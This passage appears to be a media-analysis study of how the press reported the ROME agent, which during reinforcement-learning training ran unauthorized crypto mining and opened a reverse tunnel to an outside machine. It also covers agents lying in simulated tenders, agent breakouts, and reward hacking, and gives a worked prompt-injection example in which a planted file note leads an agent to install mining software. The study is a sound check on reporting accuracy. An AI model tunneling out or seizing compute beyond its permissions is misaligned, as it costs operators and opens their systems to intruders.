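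### The Reuters investigation and its retellings

The story returned six months later, when Reuters published an investigation on 29 September 2026 into agents that run on Chinese models. Outlets including The Star in Malaysia and AsiaOne in Singapore carried it under the headline *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026). Reuters had examined more than 200 documents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the Chinese industry. It identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits.

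Most of these cases were experiments, many designed to provoke bad behavior. In one, agents competed for contracts in a simulated tender, and those running on Alibaba's and Moonshot's models made at least one false claim about their abilities in 88 percent of the rounds. ROME is unusual among these cases because nobody had set out to test it. That makes it more interesting than a staged experiment but much harder to check, since an experiment comes with a description of what the researchers did.

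The standard of comparison had also changed. In March, Axios and The Block presented ROME alongside chatbots on a social network and a blackmail attempt in a safety test. By September, agents from the American company OpenAI had broken out of a laboratory and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia had reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. ROME, which had opened a tunnel during training, looked like an early and rather modest case by comparison. Reuters reported that it had found no evidence of any Chinese-powered agent independently escaping to the wider internet or evading shutdown, whereas Axios had said in March that ROME "freed itself".

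Unlike the March stories, the Reuters report quoted outside experts. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said the results showed that the ingredients for an uncontrolled escape were present. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, did not consider the Chinese examples particularly dangerous at current levels of capability. Both were speaking about the cases as a group rather than ROME specifically. Alibaba again did not respond to a request for comment.

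ROME is a small part of the investigation, and other outlets covered that part at different lengths. Stan (2026), in *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals*, on the technology site The Next Web, covers it in one sentence, saying that the agent reached an outside machine and mined "until security systems stopped it". 黃 (2026) gives the fullest version, in the Chinese-language article *跟美國模型一起學壞？* on the Taiwanese site Newtalk. 黃 reports that the agent connected to an external machine without instructions and diverted computing power to mining, and that security systems then detected and blocked the activity. 黃 also reports no evidence that the agent had established a lasting presence on the outside computer or spread across the internet. The article dates the incident to March 2026, which is when the press reported it.

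It is uncertain whether security systems blocked the activity. Two retellings agree that they did, so Reuters presumably wrote something similar, and it may have had a source. But the technical report says only that the firewall "flagged" violations. It also says the agent used the tunnel, which is unlikely if the firewall had blocked it at once. People may have stopped the activity later because of the alarm, or somebody may have read "flagged" as "blocked".

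The reassurance about the outside computer is weaker than it sounds, because the authors published nothing about that computer, so there was hardly any evidence to find. It also considers only whether the agent was trying to leave, not whether someone outside was using the tunnel to get in.

黃 adds that researchers saw the case as a sign that AI could get around human instructions and enter real economic activity. Wang and colleagues never say this. In March, however, Axios had written that cryptocurrency "offers AI agents a pathway into the economy", and Semafor had quoted the line, crediting Axios. Other researchers may have made the same observation to Reuters, but it is at least as likely that the reporter's remark from March had been misattributed to researchers by September.

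The Romanian site HotNews covered the investigation on 3 October in *Agenții AI dezvoltați de China manifestă comportamente îngrijorătoare* (Jucan, 2026). In the headline, HotNews promised to show for the first time what Beijing was keeping quiet, although much of the evidence was in published research and ROME's makers had posted their own account online nine months earlier.

The story reached Ukraine third-hand. InternetUA's *Брехня, фальсифікації та майнінг* (2026), published on 1 October, credits the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which credits Reuters. By this stage the sentences about ROME were partly garbled. Read literally, the Ukrainian text says that protective infrastructure stopped the security system in time and that the case showed AI's ability to find ways to analyze the real economy.

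## The words in the headlines, in English and other languages

Every newsroom that covered ROME in the spring of 2026 worked from the same two paragraphs, directly or second-hand, and had to reduce them to a headline of about a dozen words. The headlines differ more than the articles do.

### Escape, rogue and more cautious wording

Two outlets described an escape in their headlines. Axios wrote that the agent "freed itself", and Live Science that it "broke out of its testing environment". Both phrases imply that the agent was securely confined until it overcame the confinement, and "freed itself" also implies that nobody else let it out. In Entman's terms, they present the agent as the cause. They also hint at stronger confinement as the remedy, whereas an engineer might start by checking the rules for outgoing traffic.

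More outlets chose "rogue", though the grammar varied. Three headlines used "goes rogue", which describes something the agent did. Da Costa's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Hijacks Cloud GPUs for Secret Crypto Mining* appeared on the consumer technology site Gadget Review, and the South African site Currency published *When agentic AI goes rogue with crypto* (2026). The technology magazine Futurism ran *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Starts Mining Crypto to Amass Funds*, a headline that survives on the news aggregator AInauten and also supplies a motive, "to Amass Funds". "Goes rogue" implies that the agent used to be obedient and then changed its loyalty.

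Some headlines use "rogue" as an adjective for the agent itself. Examples are Edwards (2026), *Rogue AI agent went off script to secretly mine cryptocurrency without permission*, on Supercar Blondie, a site best known for expensive cars, and SlashGear's *A Rogue AI Agent Started Mining Crypto, Which Left Scientists Concerned*. The mildest use is in The Cryptonomist's *Researchers uncover rogue alibaba ai behavior after experimental agent secretly mines crypto*, which calls only the behavior rogue and leaves open that the agent normally does as it should.

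Other editors avoided both ideas. Semafor wrote that a Chinese agent "attempts unauthorized crypto mining". Cointelegraph also used "unauthorized crypto mining" and added "during training, researchers say". Digital Watch, a site about digital policy, ran a plainer headline, *AI agent attempts crypto mining during training*. The word "unauthorized" comes from the technical report, so these outlets stayed close to their source.

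Some headlines were only partly restrained. The Block, for example, credited the claim to researchers but wrote that the agent "hijacked" GPUs. The word sounds violent to an outsider, but security specialists have long called mining on other people's machines "cryptojacking", a term many readers of a cryptocurrency site would know.

TechRadar's headline begins "This AI model wasn't told to mine crypto" and continues "but it tried to anyway, according to a new study". The first part fits the researchers' statement that no prompt had asked for mining. "Anyway" makes the agent sound defiant, as if it had ignored an instruction not to mine, but the researchers never wrote that anyone had given it one.

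"Off-script" appeared in Edwards's headline and in BeInCrypto's *AI Agent Went Off-Script, Set Up a Hidden Tunnel, and Mined Crypto* (2026). The phrase suggests an actor improvising, a much lighter offense than mutiny. The X account that apparently belonged to the ROME team had used the same expression about seven hours before BeInCrypto published. The idiom is common, so this is probably a coincidence, but one of the gentler phrases in the press was also the closest to the team's apparent wording.

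The table lists 18 headlines. "Secret" covers the words "secret", "secretly" and "caught", and "credited" means the headline attributes the finding to researchers or a study. Dots mark a shortened headline.

| Outlet | Date in 2026 | Headline | Rogue | Escape | Secret | Credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | 7 March | This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto | no | yes | yes | no |
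| The Block | 8 March | Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say | no | no | no | yes |
| BeInCrypto | 8 March | AI Agent Went Off-Script, Set Up a Hidden Tunnel, and Mined Crypto | no | no | no | no |
| Semafor | 9 March | Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining | no | no | no | no |
| Cointelegraph | about 9 March | AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining during training, researchers say | no | no | no | yes |
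| Oramas, Australian crypto site | 9 March | Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training | no | no | no | no |
| The Cryptonomist | 9 March | Researchers uncover rogue alibaba ai behavior after experimental agent secretly mines crypto | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Edwards, Supercar Blondie | 9 March | Rogue AI agent went off script to secretly mine cryptocurrency without permission during testing | yes | no | yes | no |
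| Currency | 12 March | When agentic AI goes rogue with crypto | yes | no | no | no |
| Tom's Hardware | March | Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining … | no | no | yes | no |
| heise online, English edition | March | AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training | no | no | yes | no |
| Live Science | some weeks after Axios | An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment and mined crypto … | no | yes | no | no |
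| da Costa, Gadget Review | unknown | AI Agent Goes Rogue, Hijacks Cloud GPUs for Secret Crypto Mining | yes | no | yes | no |
| Futurism | unknown | AI Agent Goes Rogue, Starts Mining Crypto to Amass Funds | yes | no | no | no |
| SlashGear | unknown | A Rogue AI Agent Started Mining Crypto, Which Left Scientists Concerned | yes | no | no | no |
| TechRadar | unknown | This AI model wasn't told to mine crypto — but it tried to anyway … | no | no | no | yes |
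| hi-tech.ua, English edition | unknown | Chinese AI agent decided to start mining cryptocurrency against instructions | no | no | no | no |
| Digital Watch | unknown | AI agent attempts crypto mining during training | no | no | no | no |
| **Total "yes"** | | | **6** | **2** | **6** | **4** |

Eight of the 18 headlines present the agent as rogue or escaped. Five have none of the four features.

These 18 are a sample and may not reflect the mix in the coverage as a whole. All are in English, although heise online is German and hi-tech.ua is Ukrainian. The sample leaves out articles known only from copies on other sites, such as The Independent's *Rogue AI secretly hijacked computers to mine crypto, researchers reveal*, which would have raised three of the four totals by one. The totals also depend on how strictly the words are read. Counting BeInCrypto's "hidden" as secrecy, for instance,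 would bring that total to seven.

The crypto press ran calmer headlines than other outlets. Only one of its five, The Cryptonomist's, uses "rogue" or mentions an escape, compared with seven of the other 13. Perhaps an agent that mined coins was interesting enough to people who trade them, while general technology sites needed something more dramatic to interest their readers. With so few headlines, the difference could also be chance.

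In all 18 headlines, the AI is the one acting, whether it "attempts", "hijacks" or "breaks out". Cautious editors described the act more mildly but still presented the AI as its cause, as Axios had. None of the headlines mentions reinforcement learning or side effects, or raises the possibility that a network rule was wrong. Four include the words "during training", which at least tells readers that the agent was still under development.

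Headlines also differed in whether they presented the researchers' claim as true. "Researchers say" attributes the claim to the researchers and leaves open whether it is true. "Researchers uncover", used by The Cryptonomist, treats the claim as true and credits the researchers with discovering it. Readers can't tell from either phrase that these researchers had built the agent and were describing an incident on their own servers. Someone who saw only "researchers say" could easily assume that outside scientists had examined an Alibaba product.

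### "Attempts" and "mined"

Five headlines, from Semafor, Cointelegraph, Oramas, TechRadar and Digital Watch, describe the agent as attempting or trying to mine. Eleven present the mining as having happened. Of the remaining two, hi-tech.ua's describes an agent that "decided to start" mining, and Currency's does not mention mining.

The technical report describes "attempts" to probe the internal network, but it says the mining itself was observed. It does not say whether the mining earned any coins. "Mined" is therefore close to the source if it means that mining software ran, but goes beyond it if it means that the agent made money. "Attempts" seems more careful, but it suggests that the agent may have failed to mine, which the report does not say either.

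The word "attempt" probably came from Axios. Its headline had the agent "started" on mining, but the third paragraph of the story describes "an AI agent attempting unauthorized cryptocurrency mining during training". Cointelegraph's headline is almost the same phrase, with "attempts" for "attempting" and "crypto" for "cryptocurrency". Semafor, which quoted Axios by name, also uses most of it. If both outlets took the wording from Axios, the most restrained headlines in the sample came from an article whose own headline was among the most dramatic.

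Semafor weakened the claim again in its first sentence, writing that the agent "attempted to start mining", which could mean that no mining program ever ran.

The Block used both versions. It wrote in its headline that the agent hijacked GPUs, in the first line of its summary that the agent "spontaneously" attempted to mine, and in the next line that it diverted GPU resources toward mining. The description of diverting resources is closest to the technical report.

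### Headlines and the articles beneath them

Axios wrote in its headline that the agent "freed itself" and in its opening sentence that it "went rogue and started a side hustle". Two paragraphs later, Axios described the agent as "attempting" to mine. A side hustle is usually a harmless second job done for extra money, which sounds much more cheerful than a break-out, and Axios did not choose between the two descriptions.

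The Live Science article openly contradicts itself. In its first sentence, the agent uses its "newfound freedom" to mine, and a later subheading reads "AI wants to break free". The subheading is almost certainly a pun on Queen's song "I Want to Break Free", but a reader who misses the joke will take it as a statement about what AI wants. Well into the text, the writer warns that ROME "didn't go 'rogue'" and made no conscious choice to mine.

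That sentence rejects the description of ROME as rogue, but the article still says that ROME "essentially broke out". It also comes late, so readers who stopped after the headline and the first few paragraphs read only about an agent that broke free. The writer is also a managing editor at TechRadar, whose headline on the same incident was one of the more careful ones.

The headline in the English edition of hi-tech.ua said that the agent "decided to start mining" and that this was "against instructions". The article said only that the agent "tried to start" and that users "did not give it such a task". "Against instructions" implies that the agent disobeyed someone, but the technical report describes an agent that mined without instructions, which nobody had thought to forbid.

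Tom's Hardware quoted the passage at greater length than almost anyone, including the phrase about "instrumental side effects". Its headline nevertheless opens with a "crafty" tool and says that the agent "breached safety, controllability, and trustworthiness barriers". "Crafty" is probably another pun, because the technical report's subject is "agentic crafting". Safety, controllability and trustworthiness are the headings under which the ROME team sorted the standards it wanted agents to meet, but the headline presents them as barriers that the agent broke through.

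Edwards's headline places the event "during testing", but the article stresses that it happened in training, before any launch. The difference matters mainly to readers who want to know whether the team was deliberately looking for bad behavior, as testers do.

Some articles were more dramatic than their headlines. Cointelegraph's headline was cautious, but its article said the agent "went rogue and attempted crypto mining on its own". Oramas also wrote "Attempts" in the headline, then used the subheading "ROME Goes Rogue". Semafor mentioned "fears about AI going rogue" without explicitly saying that this agent had done so.

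Many sites generate an article's web address from its headline and keep the address if an editor later rewrites the headline, so the address can preserve earlier wording. TechRadar's address still includes "rogue", so an earlier headline may have been less careful. BeInCrypto's headline uses "Off-Script", but its address refers to an agent bypassing "sandbox security", which is closer to an escape. The address on the Indian site TechStory refers to a "rogue AI" that stuns researchers.

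Counting only the six "rogue" headlines understates how common the word was. It also appears in the text, a subheading or the web address of at least six of the other 12 articles, including the one in which Live Science denies that the agent went rogue.

The mismatch arises partly because, at many outlets, an editor writes the headline after a reporter has written the article. Search engines also influence headlines. The Cryptonomist's headline contains "rogue", "secretly", "researchers" and an uncapitalized "alibaba ai", and the article repeats "alibaba ai" in lower case in places where no writer would naturally put it. The author's profile on the site describes writing "from an SEO (search engine optimization) perspective". Writing a headline this way means choosing words that people are likely to search for, with less concern for whether they belong together.

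The same goes for "secretly". The technical report's nearest word is "quietly", which it uses once, for the loss of computing power. Axios put "secretly" in its headline and reported in the text that the agent had triggered internal security alarms. The agent could have set off alarms while wanting to go unnoticed, but the technical report mentions only the alarms.

### Jobs, crimes and keepers

Writers who had more room than a headline often compared the agent to a person, and their choice of comparison determined how serious the offense sounded. Futurism's article describes a "free-spirited" agent "caught moonlighting", to the surprise of "its keepers". SlashGear's writer also complained of moonlighting, since an agent is supposed to be working for its user. The word makes the agent sound like an unreliable employee rather than a criminal, although "keepers" suggests a zoo or a prison and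 doesn't fit the comparison.

Da Costa's article in Gadget Review treated the same acts as crimes. In it the agent "learned to steal", and the paragraph about the tunnel has the heading "Digital Breaking and Entering". The agent opened the tunnel from inside, which is closer to leaving a door unlocked than to breaking in. Da Costa ends the article by suggesting that the line between automation and "digital rebellion" is growing thinner.

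The pictures matched the wording. Semafor used a photograph of the Alibaba logo, and Oramas's article has a stock image of server racks. The illustration on hi-tech.ua is labelled "angry robot". heise online published an AI-generated picture of a robot hallucinating a pink elephant in front of source code, which suggests a machine making a mistake rather than acting out of malice.

### German, Japanese, Ukrainian and Spanish

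The article in heise online's English edition, translated from German, opens with an agent that "developed a mind of its own". This may be a translation of a common German idiom, which says that a misbehaving machine has developed an *Eigenleben*, a life of its own. If so, the original was a little weaker, because people can say that a printer or a rumor has a life of its own without supposing that it thinks. Later, the article notes that the researchers do not attribute the behavior to malicious intent. Readers in both languages get this correction, but English readers would have started with a stronger impression that the agent had intentions.

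No original news headline about ROME from the spring has turned up in Spanish, French, Russian, Japanese or Turkish, though some may well exist. Coverage in Italian and Arabic has not been checked. Company blogs, later news stories and reports on other incidents show which words were available.

The blockchain company BlockEden published a Japanese blog post titled *アリババの ROME AI エージェントがサンドボックスを脱出し、仮想通貨のマイニングを開始* ("Alibaba's ROME AI agent escapes the sandbox and starts mining cryptocurrency") (Noda, 2026). The word for "escapes", *dasshutsu*, means getting out of a dangerous or closed place. Japanese speakers use it for leaving a burning building and for escape-room games. It doesn't particularly suggest that the person escaping is guilty, unlike *dassō*, which is used when a prisoner or soldier runs away. The title could also have used *bōsō* ("running wild"), which Japanese writers apply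 to cars, trains and AI, and which doesn't require intention.

Noda then contradicts the title by writing that the event took place entirely within Alibaba Cloud's controlled environment. Both could be true if the agent left its sandbox and stayed inside the company's cloud, but the tunnel led to a computer outside. The post also says the agent simply noticed that money and computing power were useful and tried to get both, so it attributes motives to the agent despite the gentle verb in the title.

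InternetUA's autumn headline, in Ukrainian, translates as "Lies, falsifications and mining: Chinese AI agents got out of scientists' control". Ukrainians also use the idiom, literally "came out from under control", for fires and crowds. It describes a loss of control but leaves open whose fault it was. The start of the headline is less neutral, since it lists mining alongside two kinds of dishonesty. The article says that agents in a simulated tender "consciously" spread false information.

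Newtalk ran a Chinese headline the same week, on the same Reuters investigation, asking whether Chinese models are "going bad" along with the American ones. The verb, *xuéhuài*, literally means "to learn to be bad", and Chinese parents use it for a child who has fallen in with the wrong friends. It implies that the adults are still responsible for the child, which "rogue" and "escape" do not.

Spanish has no everyday word with the full range of the English "rogue", which can describe elephants, traders and states. Qué!'s *Una flota de agentes IA rebeldes desembarca desde China* (2026), about a different incident, uses *rebeldes*, or rebels. A cybersecurity team had caught a group of agents that made 2,600 attempts against Amap, Alibaba's map service, over ten days in the autumn. The Spanish word suggests a group acting together against an authority, whereas a rogue acts alone and for no cause.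 The rest of the headline adds to this image by describing a "fleet" that "lands" and spends ten days "assaulting" the maps.

According to Qué!, someone had created and activated this fleet in China. If that person directed the agents to Amap, the agents were following instructions, and "rebels" is the wrong word.

### Chinese, Alibaba's or simply AI

Of the 18 headlines in the table, only Semafor's and hi-tech.ua's call the agent Chinese. The Block's, Oramas's and The Cryptonomist's mention Alibaba. The other 13 give no origin, and most of them refer to the agent only as "an AI agent" or "this AI agent".

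The more dramatic headlines were less likely to mention where the agent came from. Of the eight that used "rogue" or described an escape, only The Cryptonomist's named a company or country, compared with four of the other ten. Leaving out the origin makes the event a story about AI in general, including the software readers may use at work or on their phones. Gadget Review made this connection explicit by comparing ROME to a smart home assistant that trades shares with its owner's electricity money.

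Most outlets gave the agent's origin within a line or two of the headline. heise online has "A Chinese AI agent" directly under the headline, Gadget Review and Currency have "Alibaba's", and Axios has an "Alibaba-affiliated team" in its first sentence. But someone who saw only the headline in a feed would not have known where the agent came from.

The phrases for Alibaba's involvement also imply different degrees of responsibility. "Alibaba's AI" presents the company as the owner. "Alibaba-linked", used by The Block and Oramas, and "affiliated" are looser, which suits a technical report whose byline names no employer. Semafor's "Alibaba-backed team" suggests a separate group funded by Alibaba, but Alibaba credits the software to its own departments.

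The OECD's incident monitor used the title "Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling". The title includes the company's name, but its wording is unusually calm and describes nothing as rogue, secret or free. It also presents the mining as established fact, without qualifiers such as "attempts" or "researchers say". Of the 18 press headlines, only Oramas's also names the agent.

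By the autumn, headlines mainly identified the agents by country. Reuters wrote of "China's AI agents", InternetUA of "Chinese AI agents", and the Romanian site HotNews of agents "developed by China", as if the state had made them. The headlines named the country because Reuters was investigating Chinese models as a group. Two outlets also mentioned the United States. The Next Web wrote that the agents showed the same deception as "their US rivals", and Newtalk wrote that Chinese models were going bad alongside American ones. Headlines in March had mostly treated ROME as an example of AI in general. Six months later they treated it as an example of how Chinese AI behaves, although its behavior had not changed and its makers had released no new facts.

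## Where the articles depart from the report

Most of the articles about ROME get the outline right. A firewall flagged the traffic, the researchers traced it to an agent, and nobody had asked the agent to mine or to open a tunnel. Most of the mistakes are in what writers added, especially about the agent's reasons and the team's response.

Tom's Hardware stayed closest to the source. It names the section of the technical report and quotes the sentences on the tunnel, the mining and the "instrumental side effects" almost without a break, so readers can compare the writer's interpretation with the original. The writer introduces the interpretation, that RL encouraged the agent to try actions that earned rewards, with "It is thought". This separates it from the researchers' words, though without identifying who thinks so.

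Newser's *AI Bot Starts Mining Crypto on Its Own* (2026), a short summary of the Axios and Semafor stories, noted that the team had not disclosed how long the mining went on or whether it earned anything. But according to the line under its headline, the researchers "shut down the rogue behavior", which they never reported doing.

99Bitcoins' *Alibaba AI Hijacked GPUs for Crypto Mining* follows the report much less closely. It calls the incident "a documented case" of instrumental convergence and asks, "Is Terminator coming?"

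The table compares claims from these and other articles with the technical report. "Fact" marks an event or detail that the researchers contradict or never mention. "Motive" marks a claim about what the agent stood to gain. "Certainty" marks a question that the researchers left open but the article treats as settled.

| Claim | Outlet | What the researchers wrote | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decided that computing power and money would help with its tasks | The Block | They give no reason why it would want either | motive |
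| Mining was a way to a high score | Live Science | The reward depended on passing tests; they report no link with mining | motive |
| This was "reward hacking" | SlashGear | They do not apply the term to the incident | motive |
| ROME "was stopped" | Semafor | The violations recurred across several runs; they mention no shutdown | fact |
| The team added tighter restrictions | Axios | They describe new training data | fact |
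| The behavior "wasn't seen in the training stage" | Live Science | It happened during training, and the firewall revealed it | fact |
| The agent opened the tunnel and then mined | 99Bitcoins | They give no order and no connection | fact |
| The researchers "wrote off" the alerts | The Block | They met urgently and treated the alerts as a security incident | fact |
| The backdoors bypassed Alibaba's security "completely" | da Costa | Alibaba's own firewall raised the alarm | fact |
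| "No real-world damage was done" | Futurism | They list lost computing power, higher costs and legal exposure | fact |
| It happened "last week", with "no explanation offered" | Krueger | It happened before 31 December 2025, and they offer a brief explanation | fact |
| The authors rule out prompt injection and any other manipulation | heise online | The task prompts did not ask for mining or tunneling | certainty |
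| The mining was due to instrumental convergence | Coin Edition | They call it a side effect and do not mention the theory | certainty |

Some of these departures make the event sound milder. The claim that the agent had a financial plan is more alarming than anything in the technical report, but the claim that somebody promptly stopped it, with no damage done, is reassuring. SlashGear also wrote that the team learned of the problem from "a routine security alert", although the researchers call the alerts severe.

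### How a guess about motive became the paper's claim

The technical report doesn't explain why the agent would have wanted money. Its closest thing to an explanation is the phrase "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization".

The Block quoted the phrase on 8 March and added its own inference, that the agent had "apparently decided on its own" that more computing resources and money would help it complete its tasks. The sentence begins with what "the researchers" thought and introduces the inference with "meaning", so the inference looks like a plain-English paraphrase of their words, although it leaves out the idea of a side effect.

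The Block also left out the researchers' statement that the task did not require these acts. That statement might have led readers to ask how a cryptocurrency wallet would help an agent repair a program.

The next day, Oramas made the claim three times in one short article, each time more strongly. In the summary at the top, Oramas writes that researchers "confirmed" that nobody had programmed the behavior, "with ROME apparently determining" that the extra resources would help. Further down, directly after the quotation about side effects, Oramas drops "apparently" and writes that the agent's optimization process "identified" the resources as useful. Near the end, the agent had found unauthorized methods "that helped it perform better", so the article now reports the expected benefit as an actual one. Oramas does quote in full the researchers' more careful sentence, in which their observations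 only "suggest" what an agent can do, but it appears between the second and third versions of the claim and softens neither.

Other sites removed the remaining caution in different ways. The summary on the site Circlo said the AI "determined" that more computing power and resources would help. 99Bitcoins kept a hedge but attributed the claim to the researchers. It said they "concluded" that the mining was an instrumental side effect, then added after a colon that the AI "likely calculated" that money or computing power would help it reach its goals, which makes the calculation part of their conclusion. 99Bitcoins had probably read The Block, since its page includes a post on X that credits The Block's story, and it also says the researchers dismissed the alerts.

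After quoting the researchers' phrase, the British site TechRound presented the agent's motive as a measured result, writing that extra computing power and continued network access "improved its reward score". But the researchers published no comparison of scores with and without mining.

The last step was to attribute the motive to the technical report itself. *The Side Effect*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai, says "The paper claims that ROME independently discovered" that computing resources and "financial capital" would help it complete tasks. The post calls the claim contested and cites a prediction market, where people bet on whether the agent really acted on its own. But it questions only whether the claim is true. The paper does not make the claim, so a skeptical reader of the post could end up distrusting the researchers over something they never wrote.

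thesythesis.ai gives its reason for reading the paper this way. "Instrumental", it argues, is not a synonym for "accidental" but a reference to instrumental convergence. The argument would be stronger if the researchers had written about instrumental goals or strategies. They wrote about side effects, as the post's own title acknowledges, and they do not discuss the theory in their account of the incident.

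Shared wording ties Oramas and 99Bitcoins to The Block, but the other writers may have inferred the motive independently from the word "instrumental". Either way, a reader who found the motive in five places, twice attributed to the researchers, would have little reason to suspect that it began as a reporter's inference, qualified with "apparently".

Even writers who rejected the idea of a scheming machine described the mining as serving a purpose. Live Science said that ROME had made no conscious choice, then described mining as "a way to achieve a high-score or reward". SlashGear made the useful correction that agents have no intentions or desires and that this one "wasn't trying to mine cryptocurrency". It then called the incident reward hacking, which means that an AI finds a loophole that earns the reward without doing what its makers wanted, such as rewriting tests so that they always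 pass. Mining would count as reward hacking only if it raised the score, and the comparison needed to show that is still missing.

In the section just before the account of the incident, the researchers warn that faulty tests can teach an agent to exploit weaknesses in the scoring, and they describe filters for removing such tests. They do not suggest that faulty tests led to the mining.

The added motive changes a reader's conclusion more than any other departure. Without a motive, the story is that an agent ran mining software for unknown reasons, possibly involving an odd task, a planted instruction or an intruder. Adding one makes the incident look like confirmation of a prediction about how AI systems behave. The agent may still turn out to have had this motive, but the technical report doesn't show that the researchers inferred it.

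### Stopped, restricted and repaired

Semafor summarized the end of the story as "Alarms were triggered and ROME was stopped". Somebody presumably did stop the mining at some point, but Semafor's readers would have pictured a safeguard that worked at once. In fact, the behavior came back after the alarm went off.

Accounts of the team's response grew as they passed from one outlet to another. Axios reported on 7 March that the researchers had added "tighter restrictions for the model" and improved its training. The improved training is a fair summary of the safety examples they describe, but the restrictions are harder to find. Elsewhere in the technical report, the team describes controls on outgoing connections and a feature that can intercept destructive commands, but it presents them as parts of its software, not as changes made after an incident. A hurried reader could have mistaken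 them for such changes. Axios may instead have meant the safety examples themselves, since these were supposed to teach the model to respect limits.

Later writers took the restrictions literally. Oramas wrote that Alibaba hardened the sandbox, and SlashGear wrote that the team improved its sandboxes "to better isolate and restrict what agents can do". *The Side Effect*, on thesythesis.ai, lists the same two measures as Oramas, "safety-aligned data filtering" and hardened sandbox environments, in nearly the same words.

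The articles are also not quite right about the filtering. The researchers' safety section describes adding examples in which an agent meets a hazard and completes the task safely. The previous section describes their filtering pipeline, which mainly removes broken tool calls, unsuitable tests and attempts that did not really solve the task. In its last stage, experts check a sample of the attempts for several qualities, including safety. A writer could reasonably mention this as a safety measure, but the researchers do not say they introduced it because of the mining.

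Coin Edition's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Runs Unauthorized Crypto Mining* gives the fullest account of the response. According to the article, Alibaba's teams isolated the affected machines, hardened the networks, shut down the tunnels and terminated the mining processes, then earned praise for their openness. Alibaba may have taken all four containment steps, but none of them is in the technical report, and the article names no other source for them.

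Futurism reported that the researchers had caught the agent and given it "much stricter guidelines, so no real-world damage was done". But the researchers say the mining drove up their costs, and new guidelines could not undo that.

With these additions, the articles present the problem as solved or nearly solved. The researchers describe examples they made for further training, but they publish no test of whether the examples reduced unsafe behavior, and they say that current models remain seriously lacking in safety and controllability.

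### Live Science and the training stage

The behavior occurred while the agent was in training, but Live Science reported that "worryingly, such behaviour wasn't seen in the training stage" and came to light through the firewall. The researchers had written that their first signal came "not from training curves but from production-grade security telemetry". They meant that the security system detected the behavior, while the graphs they used to follow the model's progress showed nothing unusual.

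The term "post-training" may also have contributed to the mistake. The researchers use it to describe ROLL, the software that ran the reinforcement learning. In AI research, it means the later stages of training, after the model has learned from a large body of text. Live Science described ROLL as software for improving agents with reinforcement learning "after they've been trained". A writer who understood the term this way would think the reinforcement learning happened after training, and could reasonably call the setting a "testing environment", as the headline does.

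The error makes the story considerably more worrying. If a model misbehaves during training, its makers have a chance to correct it before release, but if it misbehaves only afterwards, training has given them false confidence. Live Science's readers would have thought ROME misbehaved only after training, although the sentence containing the error also mentions "training servers" and a later paragraph places the behavior in the RL stage.

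Live Science also reverses the direction of access that most concerns the researchers, writing that the agent "accessed an outside computer by creating a hidden backdoor". The researchers are more concerned about inbound traffic, since a reverse tunnel can let someone at the outside computer reach Alibaba's systems. They write that the agent used the tunnel, but they do not give its purpose or identify the other computer. Live Science's readers would picture the agent getting out and would have no reason to ask whether an outsider could use the tunnel to enter Alibaba's systems.

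Writers also disagreed about how the tunnel and the mining were related. The Block describes them as two separate incidents. 99Bitcoins says the agent started mining "once the tunnel was open", while Live Science says it mined first and then went "even further" by opening a tunnel. Futurism gives a reason, writing that ROME dug the tunnel "to complete its mission". The researchers connect the two only with the word "also". The Block's version is the closest to theirs, though "in another" incident is slightly more definite than the original. The other versions describe a sequence of steps, which makes the agent's actions look planned.

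### What the researchers did not rule out

heise online made a short statement that is easy to overlook. According to its article, the researchers exclude a prompt injection "or any other manipulation" as the cause.

In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read while it works, such as a web page or a file. The agent may follow the instruction as if it came from the user. The researchers wrote only that the task prompts had not asked for mining or tunneling, and a prompt injection would normally come from somewhere other than those prompts.

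Suppose an agent has to repair a program that sorts dates in the wrong order. The task prompt mentions only the dates, but one of the program's files contains a note telling developers to run a script before testing, and the script installs mining software. The agent reads the note and runs the script, and the firewall detects the traffic. The logs would show the agent starting the script, as the researchers describe, and the task prompt would contain no request to mine. Their statements would all be true, even though an inserted instruction caused the mining.

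The researchers knew about prompt injection, since they list resistance to it among the qualities a safe agent needs and planted malicious files in their own safety exercises. That may be where heise online found the term. But the researchers do not report searching the agent's files for hidden instructions after the incident. They first suspected an outside attacker, and they never explicitly say that they ruled this out.

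Coin Edition made the same mistake at greater length. It wrote that the behavior arose "purely" from the model's internal optimization and required no prompt injection, jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safety training) or external attack. Ruling out these causes leaves readers to conclude that the agent acted on its own initiative, which makes the invented motive more convincing. The sentence in heise online therefore has a large effect, even though it sounds like a technical aside and the outlet did not otherwise sensationalize the agent's reasons.

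Axios and Cointelegraph also overstated the researchers' views, attributing to them or their paper the statement that the agent "went rogue". The researchers do not use the word "rogue". Cointelegraph's account is otherwise close to the source. It describes traffic "resembling" mining and a tunnel "potentially" bypassing protections, and it does not mention money as a motive. It adds one explanation, which it credits to the team, that the behavior emerged as the agent "explored different ways to interact with its environment". This is a plausible guess, since exploration is a normal part of reinforcement learning, but the researchers do not offer it.

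### Dates, versions and numbers

The technical report does not date the incident, but its first version was public on 31 December 2025, so the incident must have happened by then. Oramas placed the training runs in late 2025, which is likely, though the report does not say so. Coin Edition extended them into early 2026, which is too late for the incident in the report. Krueger, writing in Fortune at the end of March, was furthest off in dating it to "last week", and the error weakens the commentary's case that three incidents in three weeks form a pattern.

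Krueger's claim that "we have no idea why" the agent did it is easier to defend, because the researchers' explanation is too thin to settle the question. "No explanation offered" is wrong, because they did offer one. Krueger also complains that no law required disclosure, but doesn't tell readers that the developers disclosed the incident themselves. The commentary's general statement that AI systems are disobeying instructions and resisting shutdown does not fit ROME, since the researchers don't describe the agent ignoring an order or anyone trying to switch it off.

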